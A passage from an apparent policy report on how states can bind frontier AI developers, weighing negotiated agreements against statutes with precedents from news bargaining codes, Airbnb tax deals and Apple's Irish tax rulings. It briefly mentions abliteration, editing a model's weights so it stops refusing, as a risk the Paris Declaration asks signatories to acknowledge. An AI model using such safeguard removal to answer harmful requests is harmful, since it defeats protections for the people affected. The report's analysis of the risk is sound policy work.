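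Moving a headquarters is a bigger step, and OpenAI has promised California that it will stay unless its board decides that the mission requires a move. A developer might also move to escape its own government rather than a foreign regulator. After the American government disrupted Anthropic's business in June 2026, Austria wanted to attract leading AI labs to the EU, but Toma questioned in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (2026) whether legal stability could make up for American computing power.

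Moving abroad doesn't always free a company from its former government's influence. Manus, which makes an AI agent, moved from China to Singapore in 2025. When Meta agreed to buy it that December, China's commerce ministry still opened a review of the sale.

Moving usually does less to help a company avoid a statute than a negotiated agreement, provided that the statute applies wherever the users are. A statute can also stop a company from escaping heavier duties by splitting itself up, as California's does by counting affiliates' revenue towards its $500 million threshold. An agreement binds only the company that signed it, although the home state can use one to demand notice of a move, as California did.

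### Refusing to sign

Meta's refusal to sign the EU's Code of Practice is the clearest case of a developer declining a negotiated text. A more recent list of signatures is harder to interpret. On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris, published in full in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Of the six developers and chipmakers that had signed the Joint Commitment at the White House six weeks earlier, only Anthropic and OpenAI also signed in Paris. It isn't clear whether Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI refused or weren't asked. The American government did not sign.

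The developers that signed agreed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They committed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a company that already lets someone test its models may not have to change anything.

A statute works better here because it binds companies without their consent. A negotiated text can come close if refusing it has consequences, as it does for companies that reject the Code. A company that stayed away from Paris risks some embarrassment at most.

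### Publishing the weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a later order to the developer cannot stop other people from using the model. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. When Italy's data protection authority issued an order against the company ten days later, DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still download R1 or use it through other companies, including Microsoft, which had just added it to its cloud service.

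The Italian order still did what it was meant to do, which was keep Italians' data away from DeepSeek. It would have achieved almost nothing if the authority had been worried about something the model could do, such as help with a cyberattack.

Licences are also a weak barrier. Meta's licence for the multimodal Llama models it published in September 2024 withheld the right to use them from people and companies based in the EU, but nothing in the files stopped people there from running them.

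Any duty has to apply before a developer publishes a model's weights. A negotiated agreement could require testing first, but a company that wants to publish quickly won't sign it. Under the Paris text, developers need only "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove safeguards, including by abliteration (editing the weights so that the model stops refusing requests). The AI Act is better because its testing duties cover the most powerful models even if their weights are open.

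It works less well against a developer that gives its weights away and has no staff or revenue in Europe, because *M* is then close to zero and the company has little to lose. Governments could put duties on the websites and cloud services that distribute the model, which do have customers and offices there. That would make a dangerous model harder, but not impossible, to find.

### Keeping a model for internal use

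A developer can also train a model and use it only for its own work, or share it with a few partners. According to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), an article from the Brussels think tank CEPS, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos's hacking abilities too dangerous for a public release and first gave the model to selected organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that the preview version completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time.

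Anthropic's caution was sensible, but limited or internal use also reduces what outsiders can demand. The EU's rules usually don't cover purely internal use, which can still do damage, as the break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests showed. Strict release rules could make matters worse by encouraging developers to keep their strongest models internal for longer.

A negotiated agreement works better than legislation for a host state, because the state's officials have no power to enter a laboratory abroad. The EU had to ask for access to Mythos, and by June its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among the organisations that had it. The Paris signatories also agreed to build mechanisms that can shut down models during training and internal use, which goes beyond what most laws require.

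A laboratory's home state is better off with a statute than with a negotiated agreement, since it can demand records, as California does, and punish a refusal. A state where the laboratory has no staff or computers can do little to enforce a similar law.

### Pressure from the home state

A company that stays can ask its home government to get the rule changed. One example is Canada's digital services tax, which became law in June 2024 and applied a 3% rate to certain revenue that large technology companies earned from Canadian users. On 27 June 2025, three days before the first payments were due, President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax. Two days later, Canada said it would rescind it. Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025) announced that the two countries would resume talks, aiming for a deal by 21 July.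 The political scientist Daniel Béland told Fortune (2025) that Trump had "forced PM Carney to do exactly what big tech wanted".

Canada gave up the tax in exchange for talks, but the deadline passed without a deal, and on 1 August Trump raised tariffs on many Canadian goods.

Parliament then repealed the digital services tax through the Government of Canada's *Budget 2025 Implementation Act, No. 1* (2026), which backdated the repeal to 20 June 2024 and required refunds with interest. The tax authority had already collected about C$647 million and planned to finish repaying companies by the end of April 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Canada Set to Complete Refunds of Defunct Digital Services Tax* (2026). A statute is harder to drop than a pledge, but a foreign government with enough economic power can still persuade a legislature to repeal one.

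American pressure on other countries has continued. In June 2026 Trump threatened an immediate 100% tariff on countries that tax digital services (CBS News, *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*). A month later, 25 members of Congress urged him to open trade investigations into the EU's technology rules (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). On 23 July the EU fined Google €890 million for breaking its digital competition law. The next day Trump announced an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets a president impose tariffs on countries that treat American commerce unfairly. He predicted that the EU's fines on American companies would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*).

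The EU did not retreat on AI, and the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began nine days later as planned. In November the US proposed tariffs on the EU and 13 other trading partners, but it cited industrial overcapacity rather than digital rules (Stan (2026), in *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU*). The EU could hold out longer than Canada partly because the US bought about a fifth of the EU's goods exports in 2024, compared with about three-quarters of Canada's.

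These disputes were about taxes and competition law, and a tax on mostly American companies is easier to call discriminatory than a safety rule that applies to everyone. However, few countries other than the United States and China have frontier developers, so in most countries even a neutral safety rule would mainly affect foreign companies. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports a warning he gave in November, which suggests that AI laws could become a target too.

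A negotiated agreement is less exposed to pressure from the company's home government, which has little reason to object to terms the company accepted. But that government can still stop the company from delivering, as the American export order of June 2026 did. The study of delayed releases suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to Europe's access to frontier models than European regulation.

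### Making exit harder

Governments can base duties on where a company's users are instead of where its offices are, as the EU AI Act does, according to Holland & Knight. This prevents companies from avoiding the duties by moving or restructuring, but they can still leave the market, and those that stay may not comply. When the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* examined the summaries of training data that the Act requires. It found that 20 were missing and that some of the others were vague about which models they covered. Google used one document for a whole family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate ones. Writing a summary is among the least demanding duties in the Act, so this is a poor sign for compliance with the more demanding ones.

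Like South Korea, the EU requires most developers based elsewhere to appoint a local representative, but it exempts those whose models are open-source and below the systemic-risk threshold. A representative with a rented office and no assets can't pay a large fine, so the requirement's effectiveness depends on what the state will do if the company ignores it. Brazil's Supreme Court blocked the social network X in August 2024 after X failed to name a legal representative. X then appointed one and returned in October. Brazil has tens of millions of social media users, and a much smaller country might not have got the same result.

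A small state can also adopt a rule that companies already follow. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, recommends promoting the EU's Code of Practice as a global baseline, since several leading developers have signed it. In terms of the exit condition, a developer that already writes safety reports for Brussels would pay little to send copies to another capital, and *K* is also low because the rule has already spread. The small state gets no say in the content, but this is probably the best rule available to most small states.

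Finally, states can act together, so that a company has to give up all their markets to avoid the rule. In September 2026, Norway and Finland led a call by national leaders, ministers and the European Commission for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries on 22 September, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, counted 22 two weeks later. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa.

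The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls for "mandatory" testing, but the signatories ask companies to include it in their own safety protocols, and no government promised to pass a law requiring it. The signatories also want common standards, shared reports of serious incidents and a possible international institution that could verify compliance. Eight of the countries on the first list of signatories are EU members, where the AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced models to test them, so most of the additional legal force would have to come from new laws in the other countries.

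The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September, so the call lacked the home states of nearly all the leading developers. The UK, France and Japan signed the Paris Declaration in November, along with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, which had backed the September call. But the Paris text does not demand mandatory testing before release. The change may reflect the different group of countries or the addition of companies as signatories.

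In the invented example, 21 countries that passed the same rule would put $840 million of profit at stake, and no developer would give that up to avoid costs of $220 million. The difficulty is holding the group together. A home state that objects can threaten tariffs against whichever member depends most on its market, without confronting all 21 at once. Several of the countries on the list, including Canada, would find that hard to resist, and Canada has already given way once.

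## What smaller states obtained from earlier deals with technology companies

Governments were bargaining with large technology companies over news, tax and jobs well before AI safety became an issue. The state was usually a small market compared with the company's others, so the company could leave without losing much. Host states now have the same problem with AI developers. Some of the results did not last. An official review called Australia's news deals a success after their first year, but by the fourth year Meta had decided not to renew its deals.

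| Case | What the state or its publishers got | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, news payments (2021) | Private deals worth perhaps A$200 million a year | Meta stopped renewing in 2024, and Parliament passed a levy in 2026 |
| Canada, news payments (2023) | C$100 million a year from Google, nothing from Meta | Meta still blocks news |
| New Zealand, news payments (2023–24) | No law | The government paused its bill after Google threatened to remove news |
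| US states and cities, Airbnb taxes (from 2014) | Tax on bookings, with little power to check the amounts | Many states made collection compulsory |
| Ireland, Apple's tax rulings (1991 and 2007) | Jobs and investment | The EU's top court made Ireland recover about €13 billion |

### Australia's news deals

In 2019 Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, found that Google and Facebook (now Meta) had substantial bargaining power over news publishers. The government responded with the News Media Bargaining Code. Under the code, the treasurer could "designate" a platform, which would then have to negotiate payments with registered publishers. If talks and mediation failed, an arbitrator would set the price by choosing one side's final offer. This pushes both sides towards moderate figures, because an extreme offer makes the arbitrator more likely to choose the other side's.

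Both companies threatened to pull out. Google said in January 2021 that it might withdraw its search engine from the country, but Microsoft publicly backed the code and offered Bing as a replacement. Google then signed deals with the big publishers. Facebook carried out its threat on 18 February, when it stopped Australians from seeing or sharing any news on its platform. The block also hit pages run by health departments and emergency services, which the company called a mistake.

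Google and Facebook behaved differently mainly because news mattered more to Google's search engine than to Facebook's feed. In *Changes to Sharing and Viewing News on Facebook in Australia*, Easton (2021), Facebook's managing director there, defended the company's position by writing that news made up less than 4% of what people saw in their feeds and that publishers chose to post it. He wrote that Google's search engine was "inextricably intertwined with news". Without news, people could still use Facebook to see posts from friends and family, but Google's search engine would be noticeably worse.

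Facebook agreed to restore news within a week, after the Australian government promised to amend its media bill. Before designating a platform under the code, the treasurer would have to give it notice and consider whether it had already contributed enough to Australian news through private deals. Companies could therefore avoid the code by making enough of these deals, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook refriends Australia after last-minute changes to media code*. Campbell Brown, Facebook's head of news partnerships, said the company could still decide whether to carry news, so it wouldn't "automatically be subject to a forced negotiation".

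In Australia, the threat of designation quickly brought publishers a lot of money. The Treasury's *News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code* (2022), a review of the first year, counted 23 agreements with Google and 13 with Meta, although the government had designated neither company. The companies and publishers did not share their contracts with the Treasury. Rod Sims, who chaired the ACCC while it developed the code, gave the best estimate of the agreements' value, at over A$200 million. Later accounts usually treat this as a yearly figure.

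Some of the money went to journalism. The ABC, Australia's national broadcaster, had created 57 regional jobs, and Guardian Australia had added more than 40 journalists, though it said the deals did not account for all of them. The review concluded that the platforms would almost certainly not have made these agreements without the code. That seems right, because publishers had been asking for payment for years and the companies started paying only when the law was close to passing.

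However, the companies chose whom to pay. Meta refused to negotiate with SBS, the country's multicultural public broadcaster, or with The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. Meta seems to have stopped making deals in the second half of 2021, months after the code took effect. An association of commercial radio stations said that 95% of radio networks had no deal with Meta. The model of legislative threat would predict roughly this, since Meta gained very little from another deal once it had enough to make designation unlikely.

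Designation also became harder to use once publishers had signed deals, which weakened the government's threat. Several publishers told the review that the existing contracts would end if the treasurer designated the platform. Designating Meta to help SBS might therefore have stopped Meta's payments to every publisher that already had a deal, at least until new talks or arbitration finished.

### Meta's exit and the 2026 levy

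Meta's Australian agreements ran for three years. In *An Update on Facebook News* (2024), Meta announced that it would close Facebook News, its news tab, in Australia and the United States. It would honor existing agreements until they expired but make no new ones. The company said that use of the tab had fallen by more than 80%, according to DW's *Meta drops Facebook News tab for US and Australian users* (2024). The deals it gave up were worth A$70 million a year, according to an anonymous source in Capital Brief's *Australian publishers on edge as Meta strikes AI news deals*.

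*Self deprecating and inconsistent* (2024), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, pointed out that publishers' contracts covered the use of news in Facebook's News tab, rather than by Meta as a whole, so Meta could end the arrangement by closing the tab. This is slightly overstated, because Meta said it would honour each contract to its end. But closing the tab removed any reason to renew, and stories continued to appear in the main feed without payment.

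The Australian government could have designated Meta at that point but didn't. By then it had good reason to doubt that designation would work, because the code applied only to platforms that carried news and Meta was already blocking news in Canada. In December 2024 the government announced a replacement, the News Bargaining Incentive. Parliament passed it on 20 August 2026, and the government said it was meant to stop platforms from avoiding payment by removing news.

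Australia's new law is a tax that a company can reduce by making deals with news publishers. According to *Changes to Australia's news media bargaining laws* (2026), a summary by the law firm JWS, it charges large social media and search companies 2.75% of their Australian digital advertising revenue if that revenue exceeds A$250 million. A platform owes the charge whether or not it carries any news (Stan, 2026, *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*). It can deduct from the charge 150% of what it spends on deals with large publishers and 200% of what it spends on deals with small and medium-sized ones.

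A platform with A$1 billion in Australian advertising revenue would owe A$27.5 million. It could cancel the charge by spending about A$18.3 million on deals with large publishers or A$13.75 million on deals with smaller ones. It would need deals with at least eight groups, and no group could account for more than a quarter of the charge. Deals would therefore cost a third to a half less than the charge, which gives Meta a reason to negotiate even if it removes all news from Facebook.

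The law also applies retroactively to part of the period after Meta stopped renewing its deals. According to the Australian tax office's page *News bargaining incentive*, it applies from the 2025–26 financial year. The charge is on revenue in a company's own accounting year, so a company whose accounts run from January to December owes it on revenue from 1 January 2025.

Meta called the measure a discriminatory tax with no credible connection to news, according to AdNews' *Meta argues the NBI will leave Australian journalism dependent on its revenue* (2026). The measure does lack a connection to news, but this is deliberate, because any connection would restore the way out that Meta used before. The complaint about discrimination has some support in trade law. *Australia's Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026), by the technology lobby group CCIA,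 argued that tax relief for buying Australian content could breach Australia's free trade agreement with the United States, and asked American officials to prepare trade measures in response. In April the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had already told Congress that he hoped for "outcomes" on digital rules from Australia, South Korea and the EU, according to The Korea Times (2026).

Platforms must now make deals, pay the charge or do some of each. They still decide which publishers to bargain with, and UTS (2026) argued that power "hasn't really shifted" for that reason. But they can no longer pay nobody and keep their Australian advertising business, unless Australia repeals the law under American pressure. Revenue from the charge goes to publishers under a formula based mainly on how many editorial staff they employ, so a broadcaster that Meta ignores could still get a share.

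### Canada and New Zealand

Canada modelled its Online News Act on the Australian code, as Swinburne's *Canada’s Online News Act may let Meta and Google decide the winners* (2023) explained, but gave ministers less discretion. In Australia, the treasurer could hold off applying the code as long as the companies kept signing deals. Under the Canadian law, any platform that met the criteria had to bargain unless the broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, exempted it for having already made suitable agreements.

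Parliament passed the act in June 2023. Meta began blocking news for Canadian users on 1 August, over four months before the act took effect. It said news earned it so little that removing it was easier than complying. The federal government stopped advertising on Facebook and Instagram in protest, but it had been spending only about C$10 million a year there.

Google planned to remove news too, according to WHDH's *Meta begins blocking news access on its platforms in Canada*, but that November it reached a deal with the government to pay C$100 million a year, rising with inflation, to a single organisation that distributes the money to publishers. In return, the CRTC granted Google a five-year exemption in October 2024. Officials had earlier estimated that Google would owe about C$172 million a year, so its threat to remove news may have saved it C$72 million a year. Canada did less well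 than Australia. If Sims's figure is annual and Meta paid A$70 million of it, Google was paying at least A$130 million a year in a country with about two-thirds of Canada's population.

Meta's news block hurt Canadian publishers much more than it hurt Meta. *Old News, New Reality*, a 2024 report by the Media Ecosystem Observatory at McGill University and the University of Toronto, found that Canadian news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram. Other platforms did not make up the difference, so the outlets' engagement across all the social media the report tracked fell by 43%. About 30% of local outlets had stopped posting on social media, and only 22% of Canadians knew about the ban. In the block's first month, Reuters reported that traffic data showed almost no change in Canadians' use of Facebook.

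*News outlets received $60M under Online News Act* (Legree, 2026) reported that the organisation distributing Google's money paid out C$60 million before anyone had verified the applications, and that officials were trying to recover some of it.

Meta was still blocking news in Canada in November 2026, when *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook's news blackout remains* (Murray, 2026) described preliminary talks about ending the block. Meta hopes to settle the matter through trade negotiations between Canada and the United States. *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act* (Heer, 2026) quotes Meta's Canadian policy director telling Politico that this was "very likely". Heer thinks the statement was a pressure tactic, though it may also have been a fair prediction. *Standing up for the Online News Act* (Unifor, 2026), a letter from a large Canadian union,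 protested on 2 December at reports that the government had been close to exempting Meta before trade talks broke down in August.

The evidence on the government's intentions is mixed. *News Media Canada sees ‘zero evidence’ of shift* (Legree, 2026) reported that the publishers' association met the minister's office that August and saw no sign of a retreat. By November the minister, Marc Miller, had conceded that this act and a similar one on streaming "haven't worked in the time frame we hoped" (MediaPolicy.ca, *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act*, 2026). *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants* (Geist, 2026) argues that the 2026 budget largely abandoned the attempt to make platforms pay, since it provided about C$1.5 billion of public money for culture and news. Geist has long criticised the act, but the spending gives his argument some support, because a government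 that expected Meta to start paying soon would have less need to spend so much.

New Zealand's Labour government introduced a Fair Digital News Bargaining Bill in August 2023. The National Party opposed it, but after taking office decided in July 2024 to continue with an amended version that let a minister choose which platforms to cover, as in Australia. That October, Google said that if the bill passed it would stop linking to New Zealand news and end its commercial agreements with local publishers. The government later paused the bill to see what Australia would do.

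Besides Google's warning, the bill faced opposition from ACT, one of the governing parties. Google was understandably readier to leave New Zealand than it had been to leave Canada. New Zealand has about five million people, so Google had little profit to lose there, while a third country with a payment law would have encouraged others to pass one. Waiting for Australia was sensible for New Zealand, but it meant that a change in Australian policy could decide whether New Zealand's publishers got paid.

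### Airbnb's tax agreements

Most American cities tax hotel stays, often at 10% to 15% of the price. When people started letting their homes through Airbnb, many did not collect the tax, and tax offices did not know who they were. From 2014 Airbnb offered states and cities "voluntary collection agreements". Under these, it would add the tax to each booking and send it to the authority. By 2019 Airbnb had agreements with several hundred authorities, and said it had passed on more than $1 billion in tax worldwide.

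Collecting the tax cost Airbnb little, because guests paid it. The agreements also helped the company present itself as a responsible business when many cities were deciding whether to restrict short lets.

In 2017 Dan Bucks, a former director of Montana's revenue department, published a critique, *Airbnb Agreements with State and Local Tax Agencies*. He examined about a dozen agreements that had become public, and objected to several common terms:

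- Authorities often gave up their claim to tax on earlier bookings.
- Airbnb did not have to disclose the names or addresses of its hosts, and auditors could see only anonymised records.
- Authorities promised not to audit individual hosts until they had finished auditing Airbnb.
- Many of the agreements were secret, so residents couldn't see what their tax office had conceded.

Suppose a city with a 14% tax receives $700,000 from Airbnb for a quarter, which implies $5 million of bookings. An auditor who can visit addresses and question hosts can check whether the true figure was $5 million or $6 million. If the transaction records are anonymous, the auditor can check only that Airbnb calculated the tax correctly on the bookings it reported. The city's planning department also can't use anonymous records to find flats that landlords are letting illegally.

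The American Hotel & Lodging Association, which represents Airbnb's competitors, paid for Bucks's work, and Airbnb dismissed it as an attack by the hotel industry. The company said the agreements brought in revenue that authorities would otherwise have struggled to collect, and that hosts had a right to privacy. The funding is a good reason to discount Bucks's broader conclusions, such as his suggestion that the agreements undermined the rule of law. The funding matters less for his account of the terms, because anyone could check it against the published agreements.

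Airbnb's claim about revenue also has some support. Anne Gannon, the tax collector of Palm Beach County, Florida, refused to sign an agreement that would hide the hosts from her, and instead sued Airbnb and other platforms for the tax. She lost, and in 2020 a state appeals court agreed that Florida law made hosts, not platforms, responsible for collecting it. Meanwhile, her county went without years of revenue that an agreement would have brought in easily. Without a law that covered platforms, an agreement on Airbnb's terms was often the best offer available.

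In 2016 San Francisco made it an offence for a platform to take a fee for booking a home that the host hadn't registered with the city. Airbnb sued, failed to get the law suspended, and settled in 2017 by agreeing to help the city register hosts and to remove those who did not comply. When the deadline passed in January 2018, listings fell by about half. The settlement was also a negotiated agreement, but it gave the city the information that the tax agreements had let Airbnb withhold.

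In June 2018, the Supreme Court's decision in *South Dakota v. Wayfair* allowed states to require sellers with no physical presence there to collect sales tax. Most states with a sales tax then passed laws making online marketplaces responsible for collecting it, and many of these laws cover short-term rentals. In those states Airbnb has to collect the state tax whether or not it has an agreement, and normal rules on records and audits apply. The agreements now matter mainly for local taxes. The EU has gone further by requiring platforms, since 2023, to report hosts' names and income to tax authorities.

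### Apple's tax rulings in Ireland

In the other cases the state wanted something that the company was reluctant to give. Ireland wanted jobs from Apple and offered favourable tax treatment. In 1991 and 2007 the Irish tax authority issued rulings, which are letters setting out how it will calculate a company's tax, for two Apple subsidiaries incorporated in Ireland. These subsidiaries recorded the profits from Apple's sales in Europe and many other places.

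Irish tax rulings let Apple subsidiaries assign most of their profits to a "head office" that had no staff or premises and was not resident for tax in any country. In 2011, according to the European Commission, one of the subsidiaries made about €16 billion, but the rulings treated only about €50 million as taxable in Ireland. At the ordinary Irish rate of 12.5%, tax on the whole profit would have been €2 billion, but Apple paid less than €10 million.

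EU state aid law forbids member states from giving selected companies an advantage that distorts competition. In August 2016 the Commission decided that the rulings had given Apple such an advantage, and ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion plus interest for 2003 to 2014. Apple and Ireland both appealed. Apple said the Commission was rewriting tax rules after the fact, and that the profits were taxable in the United States, where it did most of its research and development. Ireland denied giving special treatment, and worried about its reputation among the foreign companies that employ many of its workers.

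In 2020 the EU's General Court ruled for Ireland and Apple, holding that the Commission had not proved that Ireland's tax rulings gave Apple an advantage. On 10 September 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and confirmed the Commission's decision. Apple had already paid about €14 billion, including interest, into an escrow account, and Ireland then moved the money into its public finances.

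Ireland did well in the end, keeping most of the jobs and receiving the tax, but only because it lost in court. Apple could not rely on Ireland's tax rulings even though it had complied with them. A state can't promise a company something that a higher law forbids, and Apple bore the cost of this more than twenty years after the first ruling.

### What carries over to AI

The news cases are the closest precedent for a small state facing a large company, but a state probably has more leverage over AI developers than those cases suggest. News was optional to Meta's product, so Meta could remove it in Canada and lose almost no users. A safety rule applies to the model itself, so a developer can't remove the part that needs testing and keep selling the rest. It has to comply, offer an older model or leave, and customers with only an older model have a good reason to switch to a rival.

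Some AI features, such as Grok's ability to edit photographs of real people, are as optional as news was for Meta. But the governments that blocked Grok wanted that feature gone, whereas Canada wanted Meta to keep carrying news and pay for it, so Meta's withdrawal defeated the purpose of the law. If a developer withholds a dangerous model from a state, the state loses any benefit from it but gets at least some of the protection it wanted. The protection is incomplete because someone abroad can still use the model to attack the state's hospitals or banks.

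The costs of testing also add up differently across countries from those of news payments. A payment to an Australian newspaper does nothing for a Canadian one, so a company that pays in one country can expect to pay again in each country that copies the law. A test needs doing only once if governments accept each other's results. In the earlier example, a $10 million rule drove a developer out of a small country because others might copy it. If the other 25 countries accepted the first country's tests, the total cost would stay near $10 million and the developer would remain. If each country required its own tests, the developer would be in much the same position as Google in New Zealand.

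A state may also be tempted to wait, because one test can serve every country. New Zealand's publishers got nothing from the Australian law, yet their government waited to see how Australia fared. The temptation is greater with AI, because a state that does nothing still benefits if another makes a developer fix a dangerous model.

Safety promises also have no equivalent of the unpaid news outlets, which complained most effectively in the news cases. SBS knew that Meta had refused to pay it and told the Treasury's review. When a developer skips a test, nobody in the host state visibly loses money. An official testing body can make the complaint instead, but only if it sees enough of the company's records to notice the skipped test.

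In their agreements with Airbnb, cities accepted money in exchange for a promise not to look closely, and without the records some could not check the amounts afterwards. A testing body that receives a model but no information about how the developer trained it, or about incidents inside the company, has a similar problem because it can't tell what is missing. San Francisco got its information because it had passed a law first. For a state without such a law, the best time to insist on access to records is before it gives the company anything.

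A state should also avoid tying a promise to one product. Meta's Australian contracts were for a tab that it later closed. AI developers replace their models far more often than Facebook replaced its tabs, so a promise about a named model could be worthless within a year. A promise that covers every model the company offers in the country is safer. Legislation can have the same weakness. The Australian levy does not cover search services that mainly use large language models, and AI platforms are outside it, as AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026) noted. Chatbots can therefore draw readers away from publishers without their operators owing the charge.

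A government could copy the levy for AI safety by charging developers a percentage of their local revenue and waiving the charge for those that submit their models to testing. A developer could not avoid the charge by withholding one model, and the state could collect it without placing staff in the company's laboratories. But some developers would pay the charge and skip the test. A company with $1 billion of revenue in the country would owe $27.5 million at the Australian rate, which is less than the $50 million it would gain by launching 20 days early in the earlier example. Money is a reasonable substitute for a news deal because publishers wanted money, but it would not help the government learn whether a model is dangerous.

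The Apple case is most relevant to states that offer inducements, such as tax breaks or lighter rules for a developer that builds a data centre. An EU member state can't exempt a company from the AI Act, and a tax break for one developer could be unlawful state aid. Outside the EU, a trade agreement can similarly limit governments, though the Australian dispute suggests it will more often protect the foreign company than the state. A developer that wants to rely on an inducement for a data centre's twenty-year life should check whether the government had the power to offer it.

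## The arguments for negotiating and for legislating

Some host states can only bargain, because a company with no presence on their territory could ignore their laws. A government that could either bargain or legislate has to weigh the arguments for each, and many people in the debate accept some arguments on both sides.

### The case for negotiating

The case for negotiating goes roughly like this:

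1. Developers release models faster than legislatures pass laws.
2. Companies know things about their models that governments need to know, and share them more readily by agreement.
3. An agreement can cover what a company does outside the state's territory.
4. Signing a deal doesn't stop the state from legislating later.

A government should therefore sign now and legislate later if it has to.

Speed has been an argument for negotiating since at least 2023. That year, Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation welcomed the White House pledge in ITIF's *Starting With Private Sector Commitments*, partly because governments can create and refine voluntary commitments much faster than laws. The Federation of American Scientists adds that an AI bill can be out of date before it leaves committee.

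Laws are slow to pass, but one law can cover many models, so comparing the pace of legislation with the pace of model releases is misleading. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it, and it covers frontier models that nobody had built at the time. The delay matters mostly before any law exists, or when a technical detail such as a computing threshold becomes outdated. Officials can also act quickly without negotiating, as the Commerce Department did with its export order in June 2026.

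Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, gives a better reason to expect slow lawmaking in the United States. In *Governing AI Without Agencies*, he argues that Congress is slow and factional, and that the Supreme Court has made it harder for agencies to fill the gap. Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but now they mostly interpret the statute themselves. An agency that stretches an old law to cover AI therefore risks losing in court. Gavoor expects industry self-regulation to grow as a result. This forecast is plausible for the United States, but it has little bearing on a country with a working parliamentary majority.

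Eric Schmidt, Google's former executive chairman, made an extreme version of the argument about knowledge. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* quotes him as saying that nobody in government can get AI oversight right, and that he would rather have the companies define reasonable boundaries. He had a point about expertise, since leading private-sector researchers could earn nearly $1 million, far more than a government agency typically offers (Haven, 2024, *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*). But that doesn't mean companies should set the limits, because a government can demand documents or pay outside evaluators. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission do both.

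The best argument for negotiating is probably that help is harder to compel than documents. A company under a legal order may hand over exactly what the order describes, but a tester also needs engineers who will explain odd results and a version of the model without its safeguards. Developers have given CAISI such versions under agreements that nobody could enforce.

The public may never see what officials learn this way. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised this objection to the unpublished American testing framework in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026). He argues that evaluations are meant to give people a second opinion on a company's safety claims, and that outsiders can't rely on that opinion if the criteria, the evaluators and the results are all secret. He accepts that officials should withhold details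 that would help an attacker, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model.

That seems right, but he goes too far in suggesting that such a framework is worse than none. A secret test can still find a flaw that the company then fixes, which protects people who never hear about it.

The argument about territory comes partly from organisations that run voluntary schemes. BBB National Programs' *Cross-Border Industry Self-Regulation* argues that laws tied to one jurisdiction are poorly suited to global technology, and that industry standards can work across legal systems. BBB has an interest in this conclusion because it runs such schemes for advertisers. Still, a host state's inspectors can't enter a foreign laboratory without permission.

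Permission varies by company, however, and can end at any time. Haven reported that several developers promised in 2023 to give Britain's testing institute access to their models. By June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so. OpenAI had shared models after launch, but it was unclear whether it had shared any before. An agreement also doesn't bind developers that never sign it. The physicist Steven Koonin argues that no single jurisdiction can limit which AI capabilities exist, because researchers publish their knowledge and anyone can buy computing power. He was writing about regulation, but his argument applies at least as strongly to a memorandum.

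### Does a deal prevent a law?

A deal leaves a legislature legally free to act. *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reported that the Joint Commitment of September 2026 left room for federal legislation. The objection is that a deal may weaken the political pressure to legislate. Duball interpreted the Joint Commitment as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Gavoor, whom City Journal quotes approvingly, writes that companies engage in voluntary governance partly "to stave off federal or state intervention". In 2023 Pete Erickson, who runs a technology events company, told Fox Business that the White House pledge was what industry should be doing "to avoid draconian legislation".

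Companies that hope to prevent a law don't always succeed, and the size of the effect decides whether a government should sign. Suppose the chance of a law over the next few years is *p* without a deal and *q* with one, and that the deal gives the public a fraction *d* of the law's benefits until a law replaces it. Without the deal, the public can expect *p* times the law's full benefits. With it, the public can expect *q* times those benefits, plus *d* times the remaining 1 − *q*. Signing is better if

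*d* > (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

If signing cuts the chance of a law from 50% to 40%, the deal only needs to be 17% as good as the law to be worth signing. If signing cuts it to 10%, the deal has to be 44% as good. The bargaining model of legislative threats in effect sets *q*, the chance of a law after signing, at zero. The deal must then be at least *p* times as good as the law, where *p* is the chance of a law without the deal.

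Even a weak agreement is worth having if it makes a law more likely, as the European carmakers' agreement did when they missed its target.

The Joint Commitment probably reduced the chance of an American law only slightly, so it doesn't have to achieve much to be worth having. A government that signs a new pledge every year or two is in a worse position, because opponents of a law can ask for time to see whether each pledge works.

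### The case for legislating

The opposing argument has four premises as well:

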